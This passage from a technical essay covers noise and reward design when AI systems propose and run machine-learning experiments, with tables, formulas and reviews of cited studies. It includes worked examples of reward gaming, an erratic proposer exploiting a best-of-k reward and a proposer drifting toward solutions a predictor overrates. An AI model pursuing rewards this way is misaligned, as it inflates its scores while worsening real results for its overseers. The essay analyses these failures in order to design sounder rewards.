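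| Measured effect | Standard errors above zero | Expected true effect, heavy tail | Expected true effect, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 2.39 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.081 | 3.61 | 0.050 | 0.031 |

Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a measured effect that is 50% larger implies an expected true effect five times as large. A reward that shrinks every measured effect by the same proportion would therefore undervalue rare breakthroughs and overvalue ordinary results that got lucky.

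### When the errors have the heavy tail

The conclusion reverses if the measurement errors are heavy-tailed and the true gains are not. Suppose true gains are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 1 point. In 99% of experiments the error is also normal with a standard deviation of 1 point, but in the other 1% something goes badly wrong and the error has a standard deviation of 20 points.

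| Measured gain | Expected true gain |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.49 |
| 5 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.02 |

Above about 5 points, a higher result indicates a worse idea, because the result almost certainly comes from a faulty experiment. If a researcher tests 1,000 ideas and picks the one with the best result, that result comes from a faulty experiment about 98% of the time.

Such errors are common. Azevedo and colleagues give the example of a change that slows down a website, which can make clicks easier to record and a worse page look more engaging. They discarded every experiment with signs of a problem, because a few flukes among normal effects can look like a heavy tail of good ideas. In machine learning, leaks of future text into the prediction create similar false outliers, as do occasional failed baseline runs, such as the low one among the three Greek training runs. Any idea compared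 with that run alone would have seemed to gain about 7.6 points.

Heavy tails in the raw data cause a milder problem. In *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, Wang and Burke (2019) simulated tests on customers' spending in which both groups received the same treatment. A few big spenders kept the confidence intervals wide even in large samples. *Beyond Normality* (2025) found that when metrics are skewed and the two groups differ in size, false gains and false losses may not be equally likely.

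A researcher often cannot tell from the results alone which kind of tail produced an outlier. Re-running the experiment exposes a random fault, and reading the code may expose a bug. Because few results are extreme, checking every extreme one takes little work compared with running the experiments.

### Execution as a reward: search and reinforcement learning

Si and colleagues used their automated system, which implements, runs and scores a model's ideas, for both evolutionary search and reinforcement learning. They had two tasks, pretraining and post-training. The pretraining task comes from the nanoGPT speedrun. In the post-training task, the model proposing ideas has to improve a GRPO recipe that teaches a 1.5-billion-parameter model mathematics. The score is the highest validation accuracy the trained model reaches within a fixed time.

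The evolutionary search ran for ten rounds, with 80 ideas per round for pretraining and 50 for post-training. The first round consisted of new ideas. In half of the later prompts, the model saw earlier ideas that had beaten the baseline and was asked for variants combining their strengths. In the other half, it saw random earlier ideas and was asked for something completely different. The share of variants grew over time.

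| Task | Baseline | Best from search | Best by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training, accuracy | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Pretraining, minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human results come from a Stanford class and the public speedrun leaderboard. Some of the post-training gain may be luck, since 69.4% is the best result from about 500 ideas, but a 21-point gain is too large to be mainly luck. Si and colleagues reran the best pretraining recipe to time it, which also confirmed that it was much faster. With GPT-5, three rounds of search using feedback from earlier rounds found a better recipe than sampling 240 ideas without feedback. Claude-4.5-Opus kept improving over the rounds, while the other two models stopped improving early.

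The reinforcement learning experiments used GRPO to train a smaller model, Qwen3-30B. Each step sampled 256 post-training ideas or 128 pretraining ideas, and the pretraining batches needed 1,024 GPUs at once. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 steps for post-training and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 steps for pretraining, but the best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

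The proposer had converged on two simple changes to the pretraining recipe. One replaces RMSNorm, a normalisation method, with a similar method, LayerNorm. The other averages the network's weights over recent checkpoints. Together they made up 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 at the end.

### Why the average rose and the maximum did not

Higher completion rates could explain the entire rise in average reward. A completed pretraining run that only matches the baseline earns 0.307. If every completed run had earned exactly that, completion rates of 63% at the start and 80% at the end would account for the average rewards. Si and colleagues also express the rise as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066, but those figures are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which count failed runs as zero, so they don't show that working ideas got better.

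GRPO maximises the average reward, and the reward scale does little to favour breakthroughs. At the end of training, an idea that merely matched the baseline would have scored 0.061 above the batch average, and the best recipe from the search would have scored 0.072 above it. The best recipe would therefore have received only 18% more reinforcement than an idea that made no improvement. Harder ideas are also more likely to crash.

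The choice of model may also matter. Qwen3-30B put 40% of its ideas into the same two categories before any training, and the evolutionary search used stronger models. The search also showed the model its earlier results, while the main reinforcement learning runs did not. So we can't tell from comparing the two methods how much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm.

Noise could also have hidden a small improvement in the maximum. By the end, luck largely determined which of 119 versions of two ideas produced the best result in a pretraining batch.

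Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task, stopping each early and keeping the average, not the maximum, as the objective. Showing the proposer earlier results did not help noticeably. A bonus for longer output kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward didn't rise, so short reasoning was probably not the main obstacle. A penalty for resembling the previous step's ideas kept the ideas varied but did not improve their results much over the main run.

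### Rewarding the best of several ideas

Si and colleagues compare the collapse with findings from 2025 on other tasks with checkable answers. There, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds often stagnated or fell after reinforcement learning, even though single attempts improved. A direct remedy is to maximise the expected best of $k$ results. From a batch of $n$ results sorted from worst to best, $m_{(1)} \le \dots \le m_{(n)}$, one can estimate it as

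$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} m_{(i)}\,\binom{i-1}{k-1}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The weight on $m_{(i)}$ is the probability that it is the best of $k$ results picked at random from the batch. With $n=128$ and $k=8$, the top 16 results get 67% of the weight, compared with 12.5% in an ordinary average. This favours ambitious ideas, but also gives most of the weight to the results that benefited most from luck.

Consider three hypothetical proposers. The safe one always proposes ideas with a true gain of 0.3 points. Each of the bold one's ideas has a 5% chance of a true gain of 3 points and otherwise gains nothing. Results for both have a noise standard deviation of 1 point. The erratic one proposes worthless ideas that make training unstable, so its results have a noise standard deviation of 3 points.

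| Proposer | Average result | Best of eight results | Re-run of the best idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.3 |
| Bold | 0.15 | 2.00 | 0.9 |
| Erratic | 0.00 | 4.27 | 0.0 |

The safe proposer comes first when the reward is the average result. When the reward is the best of eight results, the bold proposer scores higher than the safe one, but the erratic one scores far higher than both. If the laboratory picks the best of the eight ideas, reruns it with a new seed and uses only the new result as the reward, the bold proposer comes first and the erratic one last. This takes nine runs instead of eight.

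Rewarding the best of $k$ would also encourage diversity if results had no noise, because a second copy of an idea could not raise the maximum. Noise weakens this incentive by giving each copy another chance of a lucky result. A separate diversity penalty avoids this problem but leaves fewer runs per idea, which makes each idea's result less certain. When 119 of 128 runs test two ideas, the seed noise in each idea's average is about an eighth of that in a single run, whereas 128 different ideas get only one run each.

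## What an outcome costs and which experiments to run

Re-running winners and testing ideas at several sizes both take more experiments, and experiments already use a lot of compute for each reward they produce. In the pretraining set-up of Si and colleagues, each step of reinforcement learning runs 128 ideas on 8 GPUs each for up to 25 minutes, or up to about 430 GPU-hours in total. The 68 steps take up to 29,000 GPU-hours and produce 8,704 rewards. Semenov and colleagues used about as much compute for their whole benchmark of optimizers.

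That figure leaves out the compute used by the language model that writes the code. The model makes ten attempts per idea and can revise each attempt twice, so one step of 128 ideas may need 3,840 calls. Failed runs also use compute. If 70% of runs succeed and the others fail only at the end, each valid result takes 4.8 GPU-hours instead of 3.3. Running every idea with four seeds would raise the total to 116,000 GPU-hours. Keeping the total the same would limit training to 17 steps. Yu and colleagues needed 240 GPU-hours for a larger model, with 1.4 billion parameters. At that rate, a single step would take more compute than all 68 steps did.

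When a model learns to solve mathematics problems, by contrast, a program compares its answer with the correct one in seconds or less. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) points out that generating text in bulk takes less machine time per request because many requests share a GPU, whereas every experiment needs its own machine time. Even with 1,024 GPUs, the 68 steps take at least 28 hours, and with 64 GPUs they take 19 days. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) uses small experiments partly so that it can run enough of them during training.

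### What one more test is worth

The value of information is how much running an experiment is expected to improve later decisions, and it should be weighed against the experiment's cost. A result that wouldn't change any decision has no value in this sense, however accurate it is.

Take one candidate and a baseline. Before any test, the researcher's belief about the true gain $\tau$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu = -0.5$ points and standard deviation $s = 1$. Without a test, the researcher keeps the baseline and gains nothing. One test has a noise variance of $v = 2$, as when the candidate and the baseline each run once with a seed standard deviation of 1. After $n$ tests with average result $\bar m$, the expected true gain is

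$$M = \mu + R_n(\bar m - \mu), \qquad R_n = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + v/n}.$$

The researcher adopts the candidate if $M$ is positive. Before the tests, $M$ is itself uncertain, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tilde s = s\sqrt{R_n}$. The value of the tests is therefore

$$V_n = E[\max(0, M)] = \tilde s\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tilde s}\right) + \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\tilde s}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard normal curve. (If $\mu$ were positive, one would subtract $\mu$, which the researcher could gain without testing.)

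| Tests of the candidate | Measured gain needed to adopt it | Chance of adopting it | Value in points | Value per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 19% | 0.062 | 0.062 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 24% | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 27% | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 30% | 0.178 | 0.011 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 31% | 0.198 | – |

Four tests cost four times as much as one but are worth only 2.2 times as much. If each test costs the equivalent of a 0.02-point improvement, three tests are best, and two are nearly as good. Testing four similar ideas once each would be worth 0.25 points in total, if the gains add up.

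A single test can also be too weak to be worth running, because one noisy result rarely overturns a strong expectation. If the researcher expects a loss of 2 points instead of 0.5, one test is worth 0.00004 points and four are worth 0.0019, about 50 times as much.

The same formula gives the value of a proxy run. The small runs of Magnusson and colleagues used 1.9% of the target compute, and their scores had an estimated correlation of 0.81 with the full-size ones. For a candidate with the prior above, a proxy this good gives $\tilde s = 0.81$ and a value of 0.133 points, two thirds of the value of measuring the gain perfectly. This assumes that the researcher knows how far to trust the proxy, which is doubtful for ideas that improve with scale.

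### Rules for choosing the next run

With several candidates, the researcher also has to decide which one to test. The knowledge gradient extends the calculation above to this case: run the test that most increases the expected value of the best-looking option. For an idea whose expected gain differs by $\Delta$ from the best of the others, a test is worth

$$\text{KG} = \tilde s\,\varphi(\Delta/\tilde s) - \Delta\,\Phi(-\Delta/\tilde s).$$

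Suppose that three ideas have the following expected gains, and that one test has a noise variance of 1.

| Idea | Expected gain | Standard deviation of the belief | Value of one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | about 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.027 |
| C | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.046 |

The rule picks C, the worst-looking idea, because the researcher knows least about it. Another test of A would almost certainly leave A in the lead.

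The basic knowledge-gradient rule assumes normal noise of known size, equal costs and separate beliefs about each idea, and it considers only the next test. *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy* (2016) notes that the rule is optimal when one test remains and that it eventually finds the best option. But *Improving the Knowledge Gradient Algorithm* (Yang, Gao and Ho, 2023) proves that with a large budget the rule tests the leading option too rarely, so the probability of a wrong choice falls more slowly than it could. The paper's own rule runs the test that most increases the probability of picking the best option, and its probability of a wrong choice falls at the fastest possible rate.

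Optimal computing budget allocation also aims at the probability of a correct choice, and it divides the whole budget. If option $i$ trails the leader $b$ by $\delta_i$ and has noise $\sigma_i$, the usual rule is

$$N_i \propto \left(\frac{\sigma_i}{\delta_i}\right)^2, \qquad N_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i\ne b}\frac{N_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}}.$$

If all options are equally noisy and two rivals trail the leader by 0.5 and 1 point, the rule divides 91 runs into 41 for the leader, 40 for the close rival and 10 for the distant one. The researcher doesn't know the gaps in advance, so the algorithm in *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) starts with at least two runs of every option and updates the division as results arrive. For a search that tests each idea once, those first runs would at least double the total. *A Budget-Adaptive Allocation Rule for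 Optimal Computing Budget Allocation* (2023) adds that the standard proportions don't account for the size of the budget, which matters when the budget is small. The rule also uses many runs to separate near-equal ideas, even if choosing the wrong one would lose only 0.01 points, whereas the knowledge gradient gives such pairs few runs.

Both rules belong to best-arm identification, the problem of finding the best of several options ("arms") from noisy samples. In the fixed-budget version, the researcher wants the most reliable choice from a given number of runs. Successive halving is one method for this. In the fixed-confidence version, the researcher keeps testing until the risk of a wrong choice is below some limit, such as 5%. The standard theory assumes a fixed list of options, but a proposer can always add another idea.

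Bayesian optimisation works better for a long or open-ended list of ideas. It fits a statistical model to past results, so a result for one idea changes the predictions for similar ones. It then chooses the next experiment by a score such as the expected improvement over the best result so far. A common variant divides this score by the compute the experiment is predicted to need. If a test of C takes twice the compute of a test of B, C's value per unit of compute in the example above falls to 0.023, and B becomes the better choice. The method needs a sensible measure of similarity between ideas and a reasonable forecast of compute. Dividing by compute can also lead a laboratory to keep running small experiments and never run a large one that would settle the question.

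### How language models spend a noisy budget

Research agents make these choices without any formula. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, tested how well five language models divide a budget between new candidates and re-tests. They used a simulated laboratory so that the true value of every candidate would be known. Each candidate is a string of four letters from an alphabet of 20, so there are 160,000. One set of true values, the "grid", comes from a random generator. Two others come from published measurements of the proteins GB1 and PhoQ, with the letters scrambled so that the models could not answer from memory. The best candidate in each set is worth 8.76.

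A campaign has 15 rounds of four measurements. Each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 7.3% of the true value, and 15% of measurements fail and return nothing. Only the top 7% of candidates work. The simulator rejects an order for any other candidate, and after three rejected replacements the agent loses that measurement. At the end the agent names one candidate, and the agent's score is that candidate's true value. The models had no tools and saw the full list of earlier orders and readings each round. The prompt did not mention measurement error.

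Karim and Keon compared the models with three simple scripts. The guessing rule re-tests its current best candidate a fixed number of times per round and otherwise tries candidates that differ from it by one letter. The informed rule does the same but has access to which candidates work. The model-guided rule uses its readings to estimate how much each letter adds, re-tests one leading candidate per round and spends the last three rounds re-testing its top four.

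| | Re-tests, grid | Final pick, grid | Re-tests, GB1 | Final pick, GB1 | Re-tests, PhoQ | Final pick, PhoQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 | 63% | 1.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 | 64% | 2.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 | 90% | 0.83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 | 24% | 2.37 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 | 15% | 1.72 |
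| Guessing rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 | 1% | 2.05 |
| Informed rule | 23% | 8.00 | 0% | 6.02 | 0% | 2.63 |
| Model-guided rule | 38% | 7.93 | 23% | 5.61 | 25% | 1.89 |

On the grid, every model picked a worse candidate than the guessing rule did, though by a modest 0.11 to 0.25 on a scale where campaigns start at 6.87. On GB1, two models finished about five points behind the rule. GPT-6.1 Sol's leads over the guessing rule on the two proteins are uncertain, partly because it named the same candidate in many campaigns. The guessing and informed rules also had an advantage, because Karim and Keon set the rules' number of re-tests to whatever worked best on each landscape.

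The models failed in two ways. Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested far too much. They chose well among the candidates they had measured, but on the grid the best candidate they had measured was about 1.0 below the best possible, compared with 0.67 for the guessing rule. Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the guessing rule but lost 0.38 by picking the wrong candidate from those it had measured, while the guessing rule lost 0.23 this way. In 78% of its grid campaigns, Gemini 3.1 Pro had measured its final pick only once.

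Neither a running summary of the readings nor a note on how the landscape was built much changed how much the three over-testers re-tested. A list of ten untried candidates, ranked by a simple model, cut their re-testing on the grid by 18 to 31 percentage points. On GB1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 measured only 3.9 and 2.4 different candidates per campaign without the list, and their final picks improved by more than three points with it. Running out of ideas seems to explain much of the re-testing. Noise was not the main cause, since these models still spent half to nearly all of their budget on re-tests when the readings were exact. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Karim and Keon replayed the campaigns with the last round spent re-testing its top three candidates. This recovered only 23% of the loss from wrong picks, because one round can check only a few of the dozens of candidates it had measured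 once.

The right amount of re-testing depends on how close together the best candidates are. On the grid, the ten best lie within 0.32 noise standard deviations of the top, and one re-test per round worked best for the guessing rule. On GB1 and PhoQ, the ten best span 2.95 and 6.80 standard deviations, and re-tests used up measurements without helping. Small changes to a training recipe probably resemble the grid, since the differences between their results are often smaller than the seed noise. In machine learning, a new idea also needs new code, while a re-test needs only a new seed, which favours somewhat more re-testing than in this simulation.

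Karim and Keon also trained a small policy on generated landscapes with reinforcement learning. It picked better candidates than all five language models on the grid, but it almost never re-tested its best ones, so it had not learned when to confirm a result.

### Experiments for winning and experiments for learning

All of these rules are for someone who wants the best method now. A laboratory training a judge needs results that improve the judge's predictions about other ideas, and those can come from different experiments. Ten more seeds for the two leading recipes may settle which one to use but teach the judge almost nothing. Testing an unusual idea that will almost certainly lose can be more useful, if the size of the loss distinguishes between two explanations of why a whole family of ideas works. *You can't skip exploration*, an online essay, treats research taste as skill at proposing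 and choosing experiments with a high value of information.

Choosing training examples for what they will teach is called active learning. Its simplest form tests the pairs of ideas on which the judge is least certain. If the judge gives A a probability $p$ of beating B, the result carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.29 bits at $p = 0.95$. A success that the judge already expected teaches it little. By the last step of Si and colleagues' pretraining run, up to 400 of the 430 GPU-hours went into versions of the same two familiar changes.

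Uncertainty alone can be a poor guide to which pairs to test, since a pair may be uncertain only because the two ideas are equally good and the winner depends on the random seed. A better method is to train several judges on different samples of the data and look for pairs on which they disagree. If two equally credible judges both give A a 50% chance of winning, the result won't help the laboratory decide which judge to believe. If one gives A a 90% chance and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but the result provides 0.53 bits of information about which judge is right.

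A judge that chooses its own training data can keep its mistakes. Suppose it assigns one kind of idea a 2% success rate with high confidence, when the true rate is 20%. It won't select such ideas, whether it is choosing likely successes or informative experiments, so it gets no data to correct the estimate. Several judges trained on the same records may make the same mistake, so comparing them may not reveal it. The usual protection is to pick a fixed share of experiments at random. If that share is 10% and the neglected kind makes up 5% of all ideas, 4,000 runs include about 20 random tests of it. About four of these would succeed, compared with the 0.4 implied by the judge's estimate, and that difference would expose the error. Random tests are also the fairest way to measure the judge's accuracy, because the pairs it selects for itself are unusually hard.

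### Predicted outcomes as a reward

Once a judge is good enough, a laboratory can use the judge's predictions to reward the proposer and skip most of the experiments. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues tried this with agents that write solutions to machine learning competitions. The predictor (a "world model") was a copy of the untrained agent, prompted to predict how a solution would score, so the agent could not simply be copying a stronger model. The table shows average leaderboard percentiles on two sets of competitions not used in training.

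| Reward for the 9-billion-parameter agent | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Running every solution | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Predictions only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Predictions with about 10% of groups run, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

Training on predictions alone gave most of the improvement for 28% of the compute. To see what limits it, Yang and colleagues write the predicted score as $\hat r = r + b + \xi$, where $r$ is the true score, $b$ the systematic error and $\xi$ random noise. Under standard assumptions about the training, the agent's final distance from the best possible average score is at most

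$$\varepsilon(T) + O(B^2) + O(\sigma^2),$$

where $\varepsilon(T)$ is the bound for training on real results over $T$ steps, $B$ is the largest systematic error and $\sigma$ the largest standard deviation of the noise. Smaller training steps reduce the effect of noise, but neither smaller steps nor more of them remove the $B^2$ term.

The proposer makes this worse by shifting toward solutions that the predictor overrates. Suppose flashy solutions have a true score of 0.3 and a predicted score of 0.6, while plain ones have a true score of 0.5 and a predicted score of 0.4. If the proposer starts with equal numbers of each and shifts to producing only flashy ones, its average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while its average true score falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

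Yang and colleagues therefore ran about 10% of the groups for real and used the results in two corrections. One fits a curve from predicted to true scores and updates it throughout training. The other gives real results more weight than predictions. Without these corrections, mixing the two kinds of reward gave the larger agent scores of 16.8 and 29.5, lower than it got when every group was run. With them, agents of both sizes scored between 1.2 and 3.1 points higher than agents trained entirely on real results. Part of that lead may be luck, because the scores average eight attempts by each trained agent, which does not show how much another training run would have differed.

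The corrections have limits for research ideas. The fitted curve can never fall as the predicted score rises, so it cannot rank plain solutions above flashy ones that have higher predicted scores. If both are equally common, it gives both 0.4. The proposer then no longer earns more reward for flashy solutions, but only the groups that were actually run push it towards plain ones. The proof that the bias disappears does not cover this example, because it assumes that, apart from noise, a better solution never gets a lower predicted score than a worse one.

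The weighting may also fail to detect a predictor that was inaccurate on some kind of idea from the start. Each real group gets a weight of 1 plus the ratio of the predictor's current squared error to its squared error at the end of a warm-up phase, so real results count for more if the predictor gets worse. But a predictor that is equally bad throughout gives a weight of about 2, and with 10% of groups run for real, predictions still carry 82% of the total weight.

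Competition entries may also be easier to predict than research ideas, since many differ in obvious ways and a model can recognise common mistakes in the code. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which also predicts results without running the experiments, presents its findings as controlled evidence and does not claim that they carry over to any research setting. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) argues that a predictor can be trusted only for a particular task and use, and only until it is retrained or its inputs change. Training a proposer changes those inputs at every step, so the predictor's accuracy on early ideas is weak evidence of its accuracy on later ones.

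## Learning from noisy labels and noisy rewards

Some recorded verdicts are wrong even when a laboratory runs every experiment. For a judge trained on records of the form "A beat B", a wrong verdict is a flipped label, and the label noise rate $h$ is the probability of a flip. For a proposer, the same errors are noise in the reward.

### How many more examples a judge needs

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) assumes that every label flips independently with the same probability $h < 1/2$. The learner has a list of $N$ possible rules, one of which is exactly right, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels.

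A rule that is wrong on a share $d$ of pairs disagrees with the record in two cases: the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the rule is right and the label has flipped. The total rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-h) + (1-d)h = h + d(1-2h).$$

The correct rule disagrees at rate $h$, and a rule that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of pairs disagrees only $\varepsilon(1-2h)$ more often. Noise therefore shrinks the gap between good and bad rules, and the number of examples needed to detect a gap grows with its inverse square. It is enough to have

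$$n = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2h)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong answers the learner can tolerate and $\delta$ is the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse rule. The number of rules matters little because it appears inside a logarithm. With a million rules, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 3,500 examples without noise. If 24% of labels flip, as when two ideas differ by one seed standard deviation, it gives 3.7 times as many, or 12,900. At 36%, the rate for half a standard deviation, it gives 13 times as many, or 44,700.

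These counts are sufficient but not necessary. Angluin and Laird mention a better bound by Laird that grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. The bound used for these counts assumes that one rule on the list is perfect, which is unlikely for a judge that reads only a short description of each idea. It also assumes that the learner can find the rule with the fewest disagreements, which Angluin and Laird proved can be computationally intractable even for simple kinds of rules. Finally, it assumes that the flips are independent. If a laboratory runs 100 ideas once each and compares every pair, one lucky run affects 99 of the 4,950 comparisons.

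### Close pairs flip most

Experiments mislabel pairs of ideas more often when the two ideas perform similarly. With one run per idea, seed noise reverses the order of 43% of pairs whose true results differ by a quarter of the standard deviation across seeds, but only 0.2% of pairs that differ by four standard deviations. Most wrong labels are therefore on pairs where choosing the worse idea loses little.

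More data still leads to the right rule as long as no pair's label flips more than half the time. Angluin and Laird describe a case where this condition fails. One kind of example makes up 10% of the data and has its labels flipped 60% of the time, while the rest have theirs flipped 48% of the time. Fewer than half of all labels are wrong, but a rule that misclassifies the first kind agrees with 52.8% of the recorded labels, and the correct rule agrees with only 50.8%. Symmetric seed noise can't cause this, because the better idea in each pair wins more than half the time, however small its lead.

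Statisticians measure the difficulty of a pair $x$ by its margin, $\gamma(x) = 1 - 2h(x)$, which is 1 if the label never flips and 0 if it is a coin toss. Massart's condition, also called bounded noise, requires every pair to have a margin above some fixed positive value. *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions* (2019) compares how fast learning can be with and without this condition. Excess error is how much more often the learned rule disagrees with new labels than the best available rule does. With arbitrary noise, it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Under Massart's condition, it shrinks roughly as $1/n$, though more slowly when the smallest margin is close to zero.

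Research ideas don't satisfy Massart's condition because two of them can be almost equally good. A weaker condition, due to Mammen and Tsybakov, allows close pairs but limits how common they are. The share of pairs with a margin below $t$ must be at most $Ct^{\kappa}$ for some constants $C$ and $\kappa$. As Massart and Nédélec discuss in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, this gives rates between the two extremes. For rules of limited complexity the excess error can shrink as

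$$n^{-(1+\kappa)/(2+\kappa)}.$$

If true gains follow a smooth distribution such as the normal, the share of pairs with a margin below $t$ is roughly proportional to $t$. Then $\kappa = 1$ and the rate is $n^{-2/3}$. Halving the excess error takes 2.8 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times as many under arbitrary noise and 2 times as many under Massart's condition.

A laboratory could also drop the close pairs, but it can only identify them from their noisy results. In the earlier example with a reliability of 0.2, 35% of single-run verdicts are wrong. Keeping only pairs whose results differ by more than 2 points lowers this to about 20%. By Angluin and Laird's formula, the judge then needs about a quarter as many pairs, but the filter discards four fifths of the pairs tested, so the laboratory doesn't get by with testing fewer.

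### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If the flip rates are known, the training loss can take them into account. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) restates a correction that Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. Let $\ell(t,y)$ be the loss for prediction $t$ when the true label is $y$, which is $+1$ if A is better and $-1$ if B is. Let $e_y$ be the probability that a true label $y$ flips. The corrected loss for a recorded label $y$ is

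$$\tilde\ell(t,y) = \frac{(1-e_{-y})\,\ell(t,y) - e_y\,\ell(t,-y)}{1-e_{+1}-e_{-1}}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the true label. Suppose both flip rates are 24% and the judge gives A a 90% chance of being better. Its ordinary logarithmic loss is 0.105 if A is better and 2.303 if B is. The corrected loss is −0.91 when the record favours A and 3.32 when it favours B. If A really is better, the record favours A 76% of the time, and the average is $0.76 \times (-0.91) + 0.24 \times 3.32 = 0.105$, the same as with clean labels. But the gap between the two corrected losses is 1.9 times as wide as the gap between the ordinary ones, so the judge needs more examples than it would with clean labels.

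When wins and losses are flipped equally often, the correction mainly affects the judge's confidence. An uncorrected judge learns to give an idea that is certain to win only a 76% chance, but still ranks it first. The ranking can change when one kind of flip is more common than the other. Suppose that complex ideas are better than simple ones in 60% of pairs, but failed code turns 40% of these wins into recorded losses and never turns a loss into a win. Complex ideas then win only $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of the recorded comparisons, and an uncorrected judge learns to prefer simple ones.

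| Assumed share of wins lost to failed code | Judge's estimate that the complex idea is better |
|---|---|
| 0% (no correction) | 36% |
| 20% | 45% |
| 40% (the true rate) | 60% |
| 60% | 90% |

The correction has to be large enough to fix the ranking, but not so large that the judge greatly overrates complex ideas.

This error is systematic, so more records of the same kind only make the judge more confident in the wrong answer. Correcting every idea by the same average failure rate would not fix this, because it would correct simple ideas too much and complex ones too little. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the correction to label-flip rates that differ between examples, but someone still has to find out what those rates are.

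A laboratory can estimate the random flip rate by repeating its comparisons with new seeds. If every label flips with probability $h$, two independent labels for the same comparison disagree with probability $2h(1-h)$, so a disagreement rate of 36% implies that $h$ is about 24%. This method doesn't detect errors that recur in every repetition, such as a bug in the code.

### Noise in the proposer's reward

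A policy-gradient method such as GRPO adjusts the proposer's parameters $\theta$ along the average of

$$(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x),$$

where $r$ is the reward for idea $x$, $b$ is a baseline such as the group's average reward, and $\pi_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the proposer suggests $x$. If the reward is a true value plus an error that averages zero for every idea, the error adds nothing to the expected update. The gradient is unbiased, but it varies more from one group to the next.

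The noise in the update has a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{G}$ for a group of $G$ ideas, so four times as many ideas halve it. The same runs could go into repeating ideas instead. Let $V_s$ be the variance that comes from which ideas the proposer happens to sample, and $V_e$ the variance from measurement error in a single run. With a budget of $G$ runs and $k$ runs per idea, the variance of the average is

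$$\frac{k\,V_s + V_e}{G},$$

which is smallest at $k=1$. If writing code costs little, the proposer learns more from new ideas than from extra seeds.

Standard GRPO also computes each advantage by dividing the reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains that this amplifies noise when the rewards are close together. According to *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), the squared advantages in a group of $G$ add up to $G-1$ however small the differences between rewards are. If those differences are mostly noise, the update is as large as if they were real, but chance determines which ideas it reinforces. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, only the sign of the difference remains.

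With the $1/\text{loss}$ reward used by Si and colleagues, this can happen abruptly. Suppose that each of 128 ideas matches the baseline reward of 0.307 unless it crashes, and that changing the seed shifts the loss by 0.003 and so the reward by about 0.0003. If one idea crashes, the group's standard deviation is 0.027, and seed noise changes a working idea's advantage by about 0.01. Without the crash, the standard deviation falls to 0.0003 and the change in advantage rises to about 1. Once the proposer has learned to avoid crashes, dividing by the standard deviation would make its updates mostly random.

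One solution is not to divide by the group's standard deviation, as in a variant called Dr. GRPO. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality*, this improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but made little difference on mathematics problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards. *Many Right Answers* instead divides by the standard deviation of a whole batch of groups. That wouldn't help a laboratory working on a single research problem if all its ideas form one group.

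### Does noise change the speed or the result?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO training with a checker that makes mistakes. The checker accepts a share TPR (the true positive rate) of good answers and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of bad ones. Its usefulness is $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$, which equals $1-2h$ if both kinds of answer flip equally often. The probability $p$ of a bad answer then changes over time as

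$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

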